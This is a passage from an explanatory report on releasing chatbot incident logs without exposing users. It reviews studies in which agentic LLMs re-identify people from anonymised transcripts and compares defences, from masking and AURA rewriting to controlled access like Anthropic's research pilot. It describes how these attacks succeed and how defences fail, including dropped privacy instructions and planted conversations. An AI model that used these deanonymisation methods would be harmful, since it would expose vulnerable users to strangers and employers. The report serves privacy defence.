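| Test | Transcripts | How the researchers chose them | Share identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | Scientists who mentioned published work | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | Scientists who discussed past research | 27% |
| Wen and Li, real | 1,250 | Every interview in the collection | 3.4% |
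| Wen and Li, artificial | 822 | People who had identified themselves online | 47% to 48% |
| Wen and Li, after masking | 143 | Transcripts that some system had already identified | 85.3% |

Li's rate falls to about 5%, and that of Lermen and colleagues to about 7%, when measured against all 125 scientists. The 3.4% may be too low, because the strict matching test would have excluded some correct matches. The 85.3% measures how little masking helps when a transcript is already identifiable, not the chance that a stranger could name a random person after masking. The studies are also not fully independent, since Li is an author of both *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* and *AGENTDOXX*, and three of the rates come from one collection of interviews.

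These rates don't directly apply to logs like Ruth's, because the people in the tests often had publications, company pages or press coverage that a search engine could find. In the artificial interviews, the average system confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, probably because a professor's employer, subject and papers point to one person, while a film's cast list contains dozens. A small-town bookkeeper like Ruth may have almost no public trace, so a stranger might find her harder to name than a professor.

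However, her log gives an attacker much more information. The artificial interviews contain about 800 words from each person, a tiny fraction of a log like Allan Brooks's. People also tell a chatbot things that they would leave out of an interview about work. Some people who have harmful experiences later speak to a journalist or file a lawsuit, which creates the public account that an attacker's search depends on.

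The attacker in all three papers knows nothing about the person and searches the web. The reader Ruth has most reason to fear is her manager, who knows her job, her holidays and how she writes, and doesn't need to search. None of the tests measured how often someone like him would recognise the writer of a de-identified log.

The risk also grows after publication. Wen and Li describe a large jump in ability between a model from April 2025 and one from July 2026, so even if no current system can identify the person in a transcript, next year's might.

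### Stronger rewriting

Rewriting can do much better than masking if it targets the clues an attacker would use. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a system called AURA that does this. A model with web search first finds the details in a transcript that might identify the person. AURA then rewrites only those passages, in several versions, and chooses the safest.

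They tested it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had traced to a person or a small group. The table shows how many transcripts the weakest and strongest of three attacking models still identified. The last column gives the share of linked facts, such as a person's profession together with an opinion about AI, that a model could still recover.

| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
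|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with clues chosen for each transcript | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 per word | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

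The detailed instructions, which told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, protected people much less than the brief ones did. Differentially private rewriting replaces words at random, so it either destroys the text or needs an epsilon so high that the formal guarantee means almost nothing. AURA offers the best compromise of these methods, but it has no guarantee and still failed on up to seven transcripts. Two of its versions rewrite the text with models that a channel could run on its own computers, although finding the clues still involves a web search.

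Deleting the passages most likely to identify someone also helps. Wen and Li trained a small model to find these passages in a transcript, using records of successful attacks. Removing them changed 2.64% of the characters and cut the attacks' average success rate from 75.1% to 35.1%. Masking with Presidio cut it only to 62.0%. Using false details instead cut it to 34.2%, but some systems treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

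Telling a model to protect privacy reduced the average re-identification success rate to 21.6%, but the defence is weaker than that figure suggests. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the system had already found it during its search. Anyone running a downloaded model can also leave the instruction out.

The drawback of rewriting for an incident database is that outsiders can't see the original wording. The 72% to 76% in the table measures facts about interviewees and their views, not whether a chatbot's replies kept their exact wording. If a company disputes Ruth's published log, a reader can't tell whether the chatbot or the rewriting model chose the phrase "meant for me". Someone independent would have to compare a sample of rewritten logs with the originals and publish how often the meaning changed.

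### Short excerpts

A short excerpt contains fewer clues and lets people check every line, which is why the researchers behind *DelusionEval* limited theirs to about 20 messages. The choice of passage matters as well. In the artificial interviews, the first answer alone contained 47.7% of the personal details that came up, because people began by describing their work. A channel could leave out Ruth's introduction and keep the exchange about the numbers:

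> But last night you told me the numbers were meant for me and that she wouldn't understand.

The excerpt identifies hardly anybody and keeps the chatbot's claim word for word, but it leaves out the medication and the gradual drift. Whoever picks the excerpt can also do a lot to shape the story. A critic could choose the chatbot's worst reply, and a company could choose the one where it suggested seeing a doctor. Outsiders can't detect either choice without the rest of the log.

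Publishing many excerpts from one log would restore some of the context and some of the risk. HHS warns experts to check that separate releases can't be combined to identify a patient. Anyone can reassemble Ruth's story if every excerpt carries her case number, but without it researchers can't follow the drift and may count one person several times.

### Controlled access

The remaining option is to leave the log largely intact and restrict who can study it. HHS notes that a data use agreement can limit who receives records and forbid attempts to identify anyone. Wen and Li have not released their own material, even the artificial interviews, and are designing a service where approved researchers could test systems without taking copies of the transcripts.

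Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a stricter form that the company tried in 2026. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the teams received only group descriptions and counts. They could publish what they liked, but Anthropic kept the right to review their work for user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude.

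Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that staff read every group description before sharing it, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They did trace one group to a popular open-source program, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group size. The audit is encouraging, but it assumed an attacker with only published material, so it did not test attacks that use planted conversations, which Annamalai and colleagues describe.

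The arrangement protects users well, but outsiders can't check the evidence. Neither the visiting researchers nor Anthropic's team can read the conversations behind a result, so a badly worded question can produce a false finding that nobody notices. Anthropic found one such case in the Oxford study and removed the answers to that question. It also warns that Claude will find a fault in almost any conversation if told to find one, which would exaggerate harm. A further problem for a study of chatbot failures is that the company's own model determines what counts as a failure.

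Researchers could check much more if an independent body let them read whole transcripts on its own computers, without downloading them, and logged what each person opened. They could see that the chatbot first told Ruth the numbers were meant for her, and when. A researcher could still identify her, but doing so would break an agreement and leave a record, and her manager would not have access to the transcripts.

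This form of access may also exclude journalists, small companies and critics without a university post, and readers of the published study have to trust the researchers who qualified. Whoever grants access, whether or not it is a company, can favour friendly researchers. Anthropic says it picked its three partners partly because it already knew and trusted them, which is understandable in a pilot but would be a poor rule for a permanent system. An independent body could publish its selection criteria and its refusals, and let a second team, chosen without the first team's involvement, repeat any disputed study.
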